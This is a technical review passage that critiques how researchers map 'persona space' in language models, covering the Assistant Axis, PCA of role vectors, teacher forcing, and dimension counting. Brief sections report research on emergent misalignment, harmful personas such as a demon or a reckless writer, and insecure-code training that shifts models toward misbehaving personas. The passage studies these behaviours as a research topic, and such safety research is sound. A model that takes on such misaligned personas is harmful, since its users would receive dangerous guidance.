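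Their effect on PC1 also depends on which roles they go with. Lu and colleagues observed that models typically adopted the most Assistant-like roles while still identifying as an AI, so professions are probably over-represented among the "somewhat" vectors. As an invented example, let half of the vectors be professional and half fantastical, and let half of all vectors be "somewhat" role-playing. If 70% of the professional vectors and 30% of the fantastical ones are in the "somewhat" group, then 35% of all vectors are both professional and "somewhat". If each distinction has a distance of 1 and the two directions are perpendicular, the variances are 0.25 and the covariance is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10:

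$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.10 \\ 0.10 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

PC1 is then the diagonal, an equal mixture of "professional" and "identifies as an AI". If $s$ were half as large, PC1 would still tilt 14 degrees away from the purely professional direction. With this smaller $s$ and no association between grade and type of role, PC1 would not tilt.

The default Assistant would lie near one end of such a component partly because it also identifies as an AI. Its average comes from responses without a system prompt and responses under four neutral prompts, including "You are a large language model". The Assistant Axis also partly reflects AI identification, because it subtracts only fully role-playing vectors, whose responses do not identify as an AI. AI identification could therefore explain some of the similarity of 0.71 or more between PC1 and the Assistant Axis.

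This bias is an inference from how Lu and colleagues grouped the responses, and $s$ may be small. Their map of 240 traits is evidence against a large effect. It has one vector per trait, and its judge scored only how strongly a response showed the trait, yet its PC1 also has Assistant-like qualities at one end. A component of this general kind can therefore appear without counting roles twice, but we can't tell from the trait map how much the double counting contributed to the role map.

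Researchers could test whether the double counting matters by rerunning the PCA on the fully role-playing vectors alone, which already exist because the formula for the Assistant Axis uses them. If PC1 hardly changed direction and the default Assistant stayed near one end, the double counting would not matter much. However, this would drop every role with fewer than ten fully played responses, and many of those may be professions. To keep the characters constant, researchers could take only the roles with both vectors and run the PCA once on each version. The average difference between the two versions would also estimate $s$ directly, and the cosine similarity between that estimate and PC1 would measure how far AI identification overlaps with PC1.

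### What the filter leaves behind

Ten responses are less than 1% of the 1,200 that the model wrote for each role. In the PCA, a vector based on ten responses counts as much as one based on a thousand. The ten-response vector is noisier and covers at most ten of the 240 questions. Centring removes the contribution of the questions only if every role keeps the same mix of them.

Suppose half of the questions are about inner experience and half are about practical matters, and answers to the two kinds lie a distance $g$ apart. A model may mention being an AI mainly when asked about experience. If 80% of the "somewhat robot" responses came from the questions about experience, but only 40% of the "fully robot" responses did, the two averages would be $0.4g$ apart because of the topics alone.

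Topics seem to move activations along the Assistant Axis. In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in the response's position on the axis. Practical requests kept the model near the Assistant end, and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. In the robot example, the topics would push the "somewhat" vector away from the Assistant and the statements about being an AI would push it closer, so the net bias could go either way.

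Refusals can also change which answers go into a role's vector. The list of roles includes a smuggler, a saboteur and a hacker. If a model refuses to answer as a saboteur whenever a question touches on harm, the saboteur's vector will reflect its answers to milder questions. A more compliant model would produce a less restrained saboteur from the same prompts. The filter left Llama with 377 vectors and Qwen with 463, so the two models had different inputs, but we can't tell from these totals how much of the difference came from refusals.

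But without the filter, responses that reject a role would pull that role's average towards the default Assistant. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) consider filtering necessary for a meaningful contrast vector, especially early in training, when a model often fails to show the requested trait.

A better solution is to pair responses by question. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues take the activation for each role's answer and subtract the activation for the model's default answer to the same question, then average the differences. *Many Are My Names* (2026) similarly has the model respond to each neutral prompt once without a system prompt and once in one of four personas. Pairing removes whatever a question contributes equally to every answer, even if the filter keeps different questions for different roles. It can't remove effects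 that depend on the role, as when a question changes the ghost's voice but not the accountant's. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues also combine grades 2 and 3 into one vector, weighted by grade, so no role counts twice.

Subtracting the default leaves a component that all the roles share. It made up between 36% and 84% of the squared length of their six role vectors. Part of it may be unrelated to any role, because the role prompt replaces a line in Qwen 2.5's default prompt that states the model's identity. If this shift were equal for all roles, centring would remove it before PCA, but it would remain in a contrast with the default, such as the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues reduced this risk by using system prompts for the default Assistant too.

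### How much the wording matters

Qin and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on prompt wording. Their ordering of roles by social scale held under each of their five templates. It also held for prompts and questions they had not used to build the axis, with rank correlations of at least 0.94 in both 8B models. Keeping only responses with grade 3 raised the correlation in Qwen 3 8B only slightly, from 0.947 to 0.956.

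But the distances between roles changed more than their order. The gap between small-scale and large-scale roles was 26% wider under one template than under another in Qwen, and 38% wider in Llama. Since variance grows with the square of distance, these differences would increase the variance from this split by about 58% and 91%. So when two distinctions have similar variances, rewording the template could change which one becomes PC1, even if the roles stay in the same order. The templates also varied only the instructions. The role descriptions stayed the same, and they reflect one author's idea of each character.

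In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used prompts written by four different models to extract vectors for Big Five personality traits from Llama 3 8B, then scored how well the vectors steered its personality. Prompts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a score of 9.60, and those from three Qwen models gave 9.28, 9.05 and 8.93, with the smallest model last. Even the lowest score was above the 8.39 for simply prompting the model to show the trait, so the method does not need one particular prompt writer to work. However, the scores do not measure how well the vectors agree, and two vectors can both make a model more outgoing while pointing in noticeably different directions.

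Changing the method or the language used to build a contrast vector can change its direction considerably. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) contrasts the Assistant with only the five roles at the far end of the published Assistant Axis, and the resulting vector has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with that axis. The axis was used to choose the roles, so this is not an independent replication. Vectors built in other languages had an average similarity to the English axis of 0.73 for languages with plentiful training data, 0.69 for a middle group and 0.60 for languages with little.

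These results make it unlikely that role vectors are accidents of phrasing, but they do not show that PC1 of the 275 roles would reappear if a different author wrote the materials. To test that, another model or a group of human writers could write new descriptions, prompts and rubrics for the same roles, and researchers could then compare the new components with the old.

### Alternatives to a system prompt

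Lu and colleagues suggest multi-turn conversations as another way to elicit personas. A longer conversation can reveal more of a character, but a prompted role also tends to fade. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues measured role adherence on a 0–3 scale over 30 turns. Between the first five turns and the last five, it fell from 2.37 to 2.19 for Qwen and from 2.44 to 2.11 for Llama. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports a similar decline when a model plays a human user, with all four of the prompt variants it compares. An average over many turns would therefore mix stronger and weaker versions of a role. Conversations with different characters also diverge, so researchers lose the benefit of shared questions unless they fix the user's side in advance.

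Researchers could also use a prefill, writing the opening of a response for the model to continue. Starting the ghost's answer in the ghost's voice could prevent many of the refusals and statements about being an AI that complicate the filter. The form of the text would still matter. Moskvoretskii and colleagues worked with a base model, which has had no post-training, so they elicited an "evil" character through a description, a dialogue or a story. Vectors from all three formats raised the evil score, by an average of 10 to 13 points on a 100-point scale. The vectors mostly worked across formats, but each format brought out different facets of the character.

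Training can also put a persona into a model's weights. *Open Character Training* (2025) did this for 11 personas in three open-weight models and found them more robust than prompted or steered ones. These models can answer the shared questions in character without a system prompt, and their weights are public. However, training 275 roles this way would take a lot of compute, and 11 personas can yield at most ten components. The training also adds traits to an assistant, so these personas may cover only a small region around the default. And because each persona has its own weights, a difference between two role vectors could partly reflect how training changed the model's general processing.

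Real conversations with users would show the personas that models adopt in response to prompts that no researcher wrote. But the topic would vary with the character, because people who ask a model to play a pirate mostly ask it about pirate matters. A practical compromise would be to take real requests for role-play and ask each resulting character the same 240 questions. That would keep the users' own ideas of the characters while making the answers comparable.

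## Whether averaged activations describe the persona or the text

When a model plays a pirate, it uses pirate vocabulary. The pirate role vector is the average of the model's activations over the tokens of those answers, so it reflects both the persona and the wording. Better prompts and stricter filters can't separate the two, because the responses that play a role most fully are often the ones with the most distinctive wording.

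A short calculation isolates the effect of word choice. Let $f_r(w)$ be the share of role $r$'s tokens that are the word $w$, and let $h_r(w)$ be the average activation at that word. The role vector is then $\sum_w f_r(w)\,h_r(w)$, and the difference between two roles splits exactly into two sums:

$$v_r - v_s = \sum_w \big(f_r(w)-f_s(w)\big)\,\frac{h_r(w)+h_s(w)}{2} \;+\; \sum_w \frac{f_r(w)+f_s(w)}{2}\,\big(h_r(w)-h_s(w)\big)$$

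The first sum comes from the roles using different words, and the second from the model representing the same word differently in the two roles. Suppose that, along some direction, plain words average 1 in an accountant's answers and 2 in a pirate's, while nautical words average 6 in both. If nautical words make up 2% of the accountant's tokens and 20% of the pirate's, the two role vectors lie at 1.1 and 2.8 along that direction. Word choice accounts for 0.81 of the 1.7 difference, and the changed representation of plain words for the other 0.89. Anyone who saved the activations for each token could calculate this split for the 275 roles.

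Even the second sum partly reflects the text, because the activation at "the" depends on the words before it, and in a pirate's answer those include pirate words. The model may also use those words to infer who is speaking, so its information about the persona can come from the system prompt or from the text so far. An ordinary role vector mixes the two.

### What the wording alone reveals

Text alone carries a good deal of information about personas. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) analysed 145,090 posts and comments that language models wrote under 43 personas. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies identified the right persona 32.6% of the time, compared with about 2% for random guessing.

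The researchers also averaged the word frequencies for each combination of model and persona, much like building role vectors from words alone. For 92% of the combinations, the most similar other combination was the same model with a different persona. The model's habits thus affected the averages more than the persona did. A persona map covers one model at a time, so centring would remove those habits and leave the weaker persona differences.

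Researchers could compare the 275-role map with a simple baseline by building a vector of word frequencies for each role, running the same PCA and comparing the role loadings with those from activations. If bards and ghosts were again at one end of PC1 and consultants at the other, the ordering alone would reveal little about the model's internals.

Genre is a more general form of the same problem. Fantastical characters tend to narrate and professionals tend to explain, so PC1 could partly separate storytelling from exposition. *Many Are My Names* used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many simpler features, to find features that move a model between its Assistant and role-play behaviour. On average, 76% of these features' activity occurred in stories and 19% in role-play. For nearly all of them, less than 1% occurred in the Assistant setting. At least some of what distinguishes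 role-play from the Assistant therefore seems to be common to narrative text in general, including stories in which the model isn't playing anyone.

### The same text in a base model

Of the three models in *The Assistant Axis*, only Gemma 2 27B had a published base model, the version from before post-training. Lu and colleagues had this base model read the chat model's responses instead of writing its own, a method called teacher forcing. They recorded its activations and repeated the averaging and the PCA.

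The chat model started from the base model's parameters, so researchers can compare directions across the two models. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 between the two models. The default Assistant again fell at one end of PC1. Lu and colleagues conclude that these axes probably already exist in base models and come from the pre-training text.

On that reading, post-training selects one region of a space that pre-training has already created. Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide independent support from OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. Contrast vectors for traits such as "evil" formed within the first 0.22% of pre-training and could still steer the finished chat model. But the vectors kept changing during the rest of pre-training, and each represents a single trait, so the result does not show that closeness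 to the Assistant was the leading component at any stage.

The shared text could also explain the Gemma result. Both versions processed the same ghost stories and business advice, and the stories differ from the advice in vocabulary, sentence length and layout. Any model that represents those properties should separate the ghosts from the consultants, and two models with closely related parameters should separate them along similar directions. The default Assistant would also be near the consultants in both versions, because its answers read like theirs.

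The chat model wrote all of these texts after post-training had shaped how it portrays an assistant, a ghost and a consultant. The check therefore shows that base Gemma represents the differences between these texts much as chat Gemma does. It does not show that base Gemma would produce the same range of characters, or that the characters it wrote would differ most in the same direction. The description of the check also doesn't make clear whether the base model's input included the system prompts. If it did, the instructions could have contributed to the separation; otherwise, the text alone was enough.

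Three further tests could help separate these explanations:

- The base model could write its own responses, using openings that introduce each character.
- An unrelated model could read chat Gemma's responses, and researchers could compare its role loadings with Gemma's. A close match would show that the ordering doesn't depend on anything particular to Gemma.
- A copy of Gemma with random parameters could read the same responses. It would know nothing about characters, so a similar ordering of roles would have to come from the words.

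Lu and colleagues also compared each role's vector in the base model with the same role's vector in the chat model, and found a cosine similarity above 0.99 for every role. This sounds like stronger evidence than the 0.93 for PC1, but it may mean very little. Suppose every role vector consists of a common part of length $L$, identical in the two models, and a role-specific part of length $\ell$ at right angles to it. If the role-specific parts have cosine similarity $\rho$ across the two models, the whole vectors have similarity

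$$\cos = \frac{L^2 + \rho\,\ell^2}{L^2 + \ell^2}$$

With $L = 10$ and $\ell = 1$, unrelated role parts ($\rho = 0$) give 100/101, or 0.990. Role parts that point in opposite directions still give 0.980. The comparison is informative only if the researchers first subtracted the mean role vector, which their description does not mention.

The centred vectors probably did not match above 0.99 for every role. If they had, the first components computed from them would probably have matched more closely than 0.93. The similarities between components are better evidence because PCA includes centring, so the part common to all roles does not inflate them. It would also help to report the similarity between different roles, such as the base model's ghost and the chat model's consultant. If that also exceeded 0.99, the same-role figure would be uninformative.

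Despite the similarity of 0.93, the base and chat versions of PC1 share only three of the ten roles at their two ends (engineer, bohemian and bard). The column labels in that comparison seem to be swapped, since the list under "base" appears for the chat model elsewhere in the same work. With several hundred role vectors, many loadings near the ends must be close together, so small changes can reshuffle the top five. But someone naming the component from its extreme roles would be using mostly different lists for the two models.

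### One answer under two descriptions of the speaker

A better way to separate the effect of the persona from that of the text is to keep the text fixed and change only the description of the speaker. Nadaf (2026) did this with the chat model Qwen 2.5 14B in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The paper is about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad behaviour in one narrow field makes it behave badly elsewhere, but the method applies to personas generally.

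In contrastive teacher forcing, the model first writes a response under a neutral system prompt with an instruction to answer directly and concisely. The model then processes this response twice, once with a system prompt that describes the speaker as "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once with a system prompt that describes a cautious and helpful writer. An automatic check confirms that the response tokens are identical in both passes.

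For each pass, Nadaf averages the activations over the response tokens, then subtracts one average from the other:

$$\delta = \bar{h}_{\text{reckless}} - \bar{h}_{\text{cautious}}$$

The model processed the same response both times, so $\delta$ reflects the system prompt's description of the speaker rather than a difference in the response. Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of prompts in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) and at 24 layers, which gave 288 difference vectors per domain. For each domain, the four directions that best summarised these vectors defined a subspace.

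To compare two such subspaces, Nadaf used the four principal angles $\theta_i$ between them and averaged their squared cosines:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\cos^2\theta_i$$

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space would overlap by 4/5,120 on average, or 0.00078. The persona subspaces of different domains had a mean overlap of 0.513, 657 times the random average. The lowest overlap among the six pairs of domains was 0.479, between medicine and code, so the high mean does not come from a single pair.

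The ratio of 657 overstates how unusual the persona overlap is. Activations in a trained model do not spread evenly over all 5,120 dimensions, so almost any contrast that comes up in several domains should overlap far more than random directions do. Nadaf ran the same procedure with two other kinds of contrast and found that high overlap across domains is not specific to personas. Prompts that varied the topic gave an overlap of 0.455, not much below the persona figure, and prompts that varied the style, such as formal versus casual or terse versus florid, gave 0.801.

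Nadaf argues that style scores so high because a formal register looks much the same in medicine and in code, and that the better question is whether the persona directions lie inside the style directions. To test this, Nadaf combined the four domains into an eight-dimensional core for each kind of contrast. The persona core overlapped the style core by 0.182 and the topic core by 0.097, so about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core. The overlap with style is still more than 100 times the chance level of 0.0016.

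An average over eight dimensions can obscure a large overlap in one or two of them. Here the eight squared cosines sum to about 1.46, and Nadaf reports that only the first one or two of the eight underlying correlations are appreciable, so at least one direction in the persona core must lie largely within the style core. This matters for PC1 because a persona subspace could be mostly separate from style even if its most prominent direction were mainly stylistic.

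Even with shared text, the two system prompts differ in wording and length, and all the persona prompts share a carrier sentence that may increase the overlap across domains. The contrast also covers only reckless and cautious writers, not the full range from ghosts to consultants. Still, at three layers where Nadaf kept the subspaces separate, they had a mean cosine similarity of 0.565 with the model's assistant direction, while a random subspace of that size would score under 0.03. Changing only the description of the speaker can therefore move a model along a direction related to the Assistant Axis.

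### Seventy-five roles and identical words

Qin and colleagues ran a similar test on the 75 social roles behind their Granularity Axis. They took default Assistant answers to 48 of the questions and ran up to 256 tokens of each answer through Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B under each role's five system prompts. This made 18,000 inputs per model, in which the answer to a given question was the same under every role, whether a worried parent or a central bank governor.

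They rebuilt the axis from these activations, and the roles still lined up by social scale. The rank correlation with the levels was 0.934 in Qwen and 0.964 in Llama, compared with about 0.95 in both when each role wrote its own answers. The ordering therefore does not require differences in the generated text. As before, scoring an axis against its own labels inflates the correlation somewhat, but in the separate experiment that tested each axis on a new policy domain, the average rank correlations on identical text were 0.925 and 1.000.

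That separate experiment also measured how much of the variation in activations along the axis was due to scale. It crossed the domains and levels with instructions about emotion and formality. The measure was a partial R², the share of the variance left over after accounting for emotion, formality and domain that social scale could explain. Qin and colleagues calculated it at four positions in the input:

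| Position of the activation | Partial R², Qwen 3 8B | Partial R², Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| End of the role prompt | 0.937 | 0.743 |
| End of the question | 0.553 | 0.381 |
| Just before the response | 0.864 | 0.714 |
| Average over the identical response | 0.036 | 0.153 |

Social scale explains most of the remaining variance at the end of the role prompt but little of it during the response. This is a difference between positions in the input, not between answers the model wrote in a role and answers it only read.

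The experiment's design probably explains part of the drop. At the end of the role prompt, the question has not yet appeared, so the activation is the same for all 24 questions. During the response, the text differs from question to question, and the regression has no term for the question. This extra variation reduces the share of variation due to scale even if the effect of scale stays the same. But the effect itself also seems to weaken. Its estimated size fell to roughly a third of the earlier value in both models, although the comparison is approximate because the researchers rebuilt the axis at each position.

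One reason may be that the text contradicts the role. Two hundred tokens of ordinary Assistant prose are good evidence that the speaker is not a worried parent, even if the system prompt assigns that role. Teacher forcing with neutral text may therefore underestimate how strongly a model represents a role it is actually playing.

On identical text, an instruction to use "formal policy-style language" moved activations along the scale axis about as far as two levels of social scale in Qwen and two and a half in Llama. The model wrote nothing, so formal words in the response can't explain the shift. The instruction alone changed how the model processed the text. This limits the whole approach, because fixing the text removes actual differences in style, but the model may still represent the style it was told to use.

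Wording may also account for much of the scale information when the roles write their own answers. In an exploratory analysis of those answers, Qin and colleagues found no significant relationship with scale after using word lists to control for vocabulary (partial correlation 0.04). Word lists are a crude control, and using vocabulary that differs by social scale is part of speaking as a central banker. But the result is consistent with a direction that the model can derive from the prompt and that the text normally reinforces.

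A similar ordering of roles at two positions also does not mean that the model uses the same direction at both. In Qwen, the axis from the end of the role prompt had a cosine similarity of only 0.160 with the axis from the averaged responses, an angle of about 81 degrees. The model apparently represents social scale in both places but in largely different directions. The most useful way to separate persona from text would be to compare the axis from identical responses with the axis from the roles' own responses. If these pointed the same way, the published axis would mostly reflect the persona. If they were nearly perpendicular, much of the published axis's direction would come from the text, even though both axes put the roles in the right order.

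### How averaging makes a faint signal look strong

An excellent ordering alongside a partial R² of 0.036 may look contradictory, but averaging produces this combination routinely. Suppose the activation for response $i$ in role $r$ is

$$x_{r,i} = \mu_r + \varepsilon_{r,i}$$

where $\mu_r$ is the role's true average and $\varepsilon_{r,i}$ is everything particular to that response, such as its subject and the randomness in generating it. Let $B$ be the covariance of the true averages between roles and $W$ the covariance of responses within a role. If the responses are independent, the average of $n$ of them has noise with covariance $nW/n^2 = W/n$, so

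$$\text{Cov}(\bar{x}_r) = B + \frac{W}{n}$$

Averaging leaves the differences between roles intact and divides everything else by the number of responses. As an illustration, let the variance be 1 between roles and 50 within them:

| Responses per role | Variance from roles | Variance from everything else | Share from roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| 1,200 | 1 | 0.04 | 96% |

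The PCA in *The Assistant Axis* usually uses data closer to the last row. In Gemma, four components explain 70% of the variance between averages, but they could explain very little of the variance between individual responses. A researcher who wants to identify a model's persona in a single conversation has to use data closer to the first row.

Qwen's value of 0.036 on identical text implies a similar signal-to-noise ratio. If the remaining variation were independent across responses, averaging 1,200 of them would raise the share of variation due to scale to about 98%, so a weak but consistent effect of the prompt would dominate the averages.

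Averaging can't separate the persona from features of the text that are consistent across responses. Pirate vocabulary occurs in most of the pirate's answers, so its effect remains in $\mu_r$. Collecting more responses would give a more precise estimate of the same mixture of persona and text.

The 1,200 responses are not fully independent either, because each role has only five system prompts. Suppose that 5 of the 50 units of variance within roles come from the wording of the system prompt. Averaging divides those 5 units by 5 and the other 45 by 1,200, which leaves noise of 1.04 and lowers the roles' share from 96% to 49%. In that case, writing more system prompts would reduce the noise far more than asking more questions. Researchers could estimate this part of the variance from the existing responses by computing a separate vector for each prompt and measuring how far apart a role's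 five vectors lie.

### Layer, position and length

Lu and colleagues used the middle layer of each model, but the middle of one network may not correspond to the middle of another. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) calculated response-averaged contrast vectors for six personas, such as evil and humorous, at every layer of two models. The directions changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply at one layer and then stayed stable. This turn was at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B and at layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Using the middle layer would therefore take activations from before the turn in Qwen and after it in Llama.

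Izawa and colleagues traced the turn to three attention heads (components that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones) in each model. They named these "Style Modulation Heads" because the heads mainly affected how the model wrote and had little effect on facts or on following instructions. In these two models at least, the same few heads seem to handle both persona and style, which would make it hard to separate the two by choosing a particular layer.

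The order of roles along a component can be fairly robust to the choice of layer, even though the component's share of the variance may vary a great deal. In the larger models that Qin and colleagues studied, the five levels of the social scale came out in the right order at 59 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and at all 80 layers in Llama 3.1 70B. But PC1's share of the variance ranged from 42% to 73% across Qwen's layers and from 29% to 68% across Llama's.

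Researchers must also decide which tokens to use. An average over the response captures what the model does while it generates the response, but it also reflects the words in the response. A single activation from the end of the prompt includes nothing from the response. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026), a study of AI agents that divide up a task, compared prompts for the same subtask with and without a role instruction and found a clear and consistent shift in activations, judging from PCA plots. This shift shows that the instruction has an effect, but some of that effect could come from the extra text in the prompt.

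Averaging over the response also causes a problem when roles produce responses of different lengths, because longer responses include later token positions. Suppose activations drift by an amount $g$ along some direction for every 100 tokens, whatever the role. A hermit who answers in 200 tokens has an average position of about 100, and a consultant who writes 600 tokens has an average position of about 300. Their role vectors would differ by $2g$ even if the model represented the two characters identically. Averaging only the first 200 tokens of each response would remove this difference. Researchers could also leave out formatting tokens, such as those for a consultant's bullet points, because differences in layout would remain in the shortened responses.

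Another check is to find where a finished direction is most active in ordinary text. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) did this for emotion vectors, because of an earlier warning that such vectors might track incidental details of the setting used to produce them. The vectors' strongest responses were to meaningful words well more often than chance would predict, although some were to structural features of the text. For PC1, researchers could examine the passages from novels, manuals and letters with the most extreme scores in each direction. If a ghost's first-person account scored like a manual whenever its prose was plain, the component would be measuring prose style rather than persona.

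The most direct test would repeat the original PCA with activations from just before the first token of the response, when the model has processed the role prompt and the question but has not generated any text. The partial R² for social scale at that point was still 0.864 in Qwen and 0.714 in Llama. The test could reuse the 275 roles, their prompts and the 240 questions, and would need no new responses. If bards and consultants still lay at opposite ends of PC1, with the default Assistant near the consultants, the words of the responses could not explain that arrangement. The main remaining textual explanation would be the wording of the system prompts, which researchers could test by rewriting the prompts.

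## What principal components can show about the number of dimensions

PCA returns ordered, perpendicular components for any data, including random numbers. Even if role vectors reflected only the persona, their principal components might not match the ways a model distinguishes characters. The claims that persona space has few dimensions and that closeness to the Assistant is the first therefore need evidence from outside the method.

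### What PCA guarantees

The first $k$ principal components capture at least as much variance as any other $k$ directions, and the roles' positions on different components are uncorrelated. Both properties follow from the calculation. The calculation also makes PC1 and PC2 perpendicular, so the right angle between them is not evidence that a model keeps two traits separate.

The real causes of variation are often correlated. Suppose characters differ in expertise and formality, and each moves the activation along its own direction, with the two directions at right angles. Expertise has a variance of 5 and formality a variance of 2. Experts on the list tend to be formal, so the two have a covariance of 2:

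$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 6 and 1. PC1 is (0.89, 0.45), a blend of expertise and formality that explains 86% of the variance. PC2 is (0.45, −0.89), with informal experts at one end and formal novices at the other. Neither component matches either cause, but someone might still name PC1 "professionalism" and look for a single mechanism behind it.

Factor analysis, a relative of PCA, treats this as a choice of axes. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, describes its standard model, in which each measurement is a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors plus its own noise. The data do not determine the factors uniquely, because other axes in the same plane fit equally well. Analysts therefore rotate the axes to make them easier to interpret, usually by looking for factors that each affect only some of the measurements.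 Some rotations keep the factors uncorrelated. Oblique rotations let them correlate, and only an oblique rotation could recover expertise and formality here.

Rotation keeps the plane and its total variance of 7, but it changes how much each axis explains. On the original axes, expertise explains 71% of the variance and formality 29%. A claim that the Assistant differs from other roles within a certain plane would still hold after rotation, but a claim that one axis explains 86% of the variance would not. Researchers also need a criterion for choosing the rotation, and the usual one may not suit role vectors, because single activation coordinates often have no clear meaning. They could instead look for a set of axes where each role loads highly on only a few.

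The order of the components also doesn't show which ones affect behaviour most. Components are ordered by variance, which measures how widely activations spread along a direction, but a direction's effect on behaviour depends on how later layers use it. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" lie at similar distances from the Assistant, but the demon prompt led to more harmful answers. The difference between those two characters matters a great deal for safety, even if it accounts for little of the variance.

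### When a component's direction is unstable

If two components have equal variance, any pair of perpendicular directions in their plane would serve equally well, so a small change in the list of roles can turn both. Suppose two uncorrelated directions have variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. In a sample of $n$ independent roles, they will show a chance covariance of about $\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2/n}$. This turns the components by an angle $\theta$, where

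$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2/n}}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}$$

With 275 roles, the typical error is about 3 degrees when the variances are 10 and 3, and about 24 degrees when they are 10 and 9.

A leading component should be fairly stable if it explains much more variance than the next. In the social-scale map of Qwen 3 8B, PC1 explains 52.6% of the variance. After Qin and colleagues removed the Granularity Axis, the largest remaining component explained only 12.8%. Later components are less certain to be stable. In Llama 3.3 70B, it takes 19 components to explain 70% of the variance, so many of them probably have similar eigenvalues. Two models could then share a plane but have different components within it, so comparing PC3 in one model with PC3 in the other would understate their agreement.

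The bootstrap estimates how much the direction of the first principal component (PC1) depends on which roles were sampled. Researchers draw 275 roles at random from the list, allowing repeats, then recompute the components and record how far PC1 has turned. Repeating this a thousand times gives a distribution of angles. Each draw should keep a role's "fully" and "somewhat" vectors together, because they are not independent.

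The bootstrap is less suited to counting dimensions because a draw with repeats contains only about 63% of the roles (174 of 275), and fewer distinct roles tend to need fewer components. The 80% draws in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* avoid repeats. Lu and colleagues give their counts of 4, 8 and 19 as single numbers, so we can't tell how much the counts would change with a different sample of similar roles.

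### Three ways to count the same components

PCA gives no reason to stop at 70% of the variance rather than at some other percentage. *Who Owns That?* (2026), a study of judgments about ownership, uses 80%, which takes 18 components for people's answers and 14 for those of language models. Any threshold also ignores how the remaining variance is distributed. Suppose four components explain 17.5% each, so that the space has four dimensions by the 70% rule. Reaching 90% would take eight components if the remaining 30% came from six components with 5% each, but 204 if it came from 300 components with 0.1% each.

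The count for a single model can also change depending on whether researchers use roles or traits. With 240 traits, explaining 70% of the variance takes four components in Gemma, four in Qwen and seven in Llama. Llama needs 19 components with roles, so neither 19 nor seven can be the number of persona dimensions in Llama. Each trait vector is the difference between two averages, and taking that difference may remove variation that role vectors keep.

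The participation ratio needs no threshold:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

One measure of effective rank divides the square of the eigenvalues' sum by the sum of their squares. It gives 4 for four equal eigenvalues and 1 for a single non-zero eigenvalue. For eigenvalues of 6, 2, 1 and 1, it gives 100/42, or about 2.4. For the same eigenvalues, the 70% rule gives two components, and another measure of effective rank, based on the entropy of the variance shares, gives 3.0. Qin and colleagues use both measures of effective rank in different analyses and warn against comparing them.

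Because the participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, a large PC1 can almost determine it. If PC1 explains a share $p_1$ of the variance, the ratio cannot exceed $1/p_1^2$. The actual ratio is 3.39 against a limit of 3.62 in Qwen 3 8B, and 8.56 against a limit of 10.25 in Llama 3.1 70B. These ratios therefore contain little information beyond PC1's share.

Variance outside the dominant direction can be much less concentrated. In Qwen 3 8B, the Granularity Axis accounts for 50.2% of the variance among the 75 roles. The shares that Qin and colleagues report for the other half imply a participation ratio between 7 and 13, at least twice that of the whole space. A participation ratio near 3 for the whole space therefore reflects one dominant direction and many smaller ones.

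The participation ratio is more useful for comparing models that have processed the same personas in the same way. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* compares Qwen3-235B before and after training on insecure code. The ratio at the final layer fell by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Every version processed the same personas, so the choice of personas is less likely to explain the difference. However, the study has only one training run of each kind.

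### What a null model has to include

Researchers need a null model to decide whether 4, 8 or 19 is a small number of dimensions. A null model is a calculation of what they would see without the structure they claim to have found. The number of activation coordinates is a poor comparison because Gemma has thousands, while 448 centred role vectors can vary along at most 447 directions. Vectors spread evenly over those directions would be a better comparison, but still too weak a test, because activations vary much more along some directions than others.

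Suppose activations vary along 5,000 directions, and the variance along the $k$th direction is proportional to $k^{-1.5}$. The first six directions then account for 71% of the total variance. Several hundred random vectors drawn with these variances would need about six components to reach 70%. This count is between those for Gemma and Qwen, even though the random vectors have nothing to do with personas.

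Parallel analysis is a standard null model for counting components. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) traces it to Horn's 1965 proposal to simulate data with the same variances as the original but no correlations. In the version Dobriban studies, the data form a table with one row per sample and one column per measurement, and the researcher shuffles each column separately. With role vectors, the ghost might get one coordinate from the accountant and the next from the bard. The first component counts as real if it is larger than a chosen percentile, often the 95th, of the first components from many shuffled tables. The researcher then tests each later component in the same way and stops at the first failure.

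*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a second eigenvalue of 1.49 in an analysis of six AI benchmarks. The common rule of keeping every component with an eigenvalue above 1 would have kept the second one. But that component did not pass parallel analysis, because the 95th percentile of eigenvalues from shuffled data was 1.92.

Dobriban proved that parallel analysis finds the components that stand clearly above the noise when the data have many coordinates and each component involves more than a few of them. The samples must also be independent, and so must the noise in different coordinates. Role vectors have many coordinates but probably violate the other conditions in ways that affect how many components parallel analysis finds.

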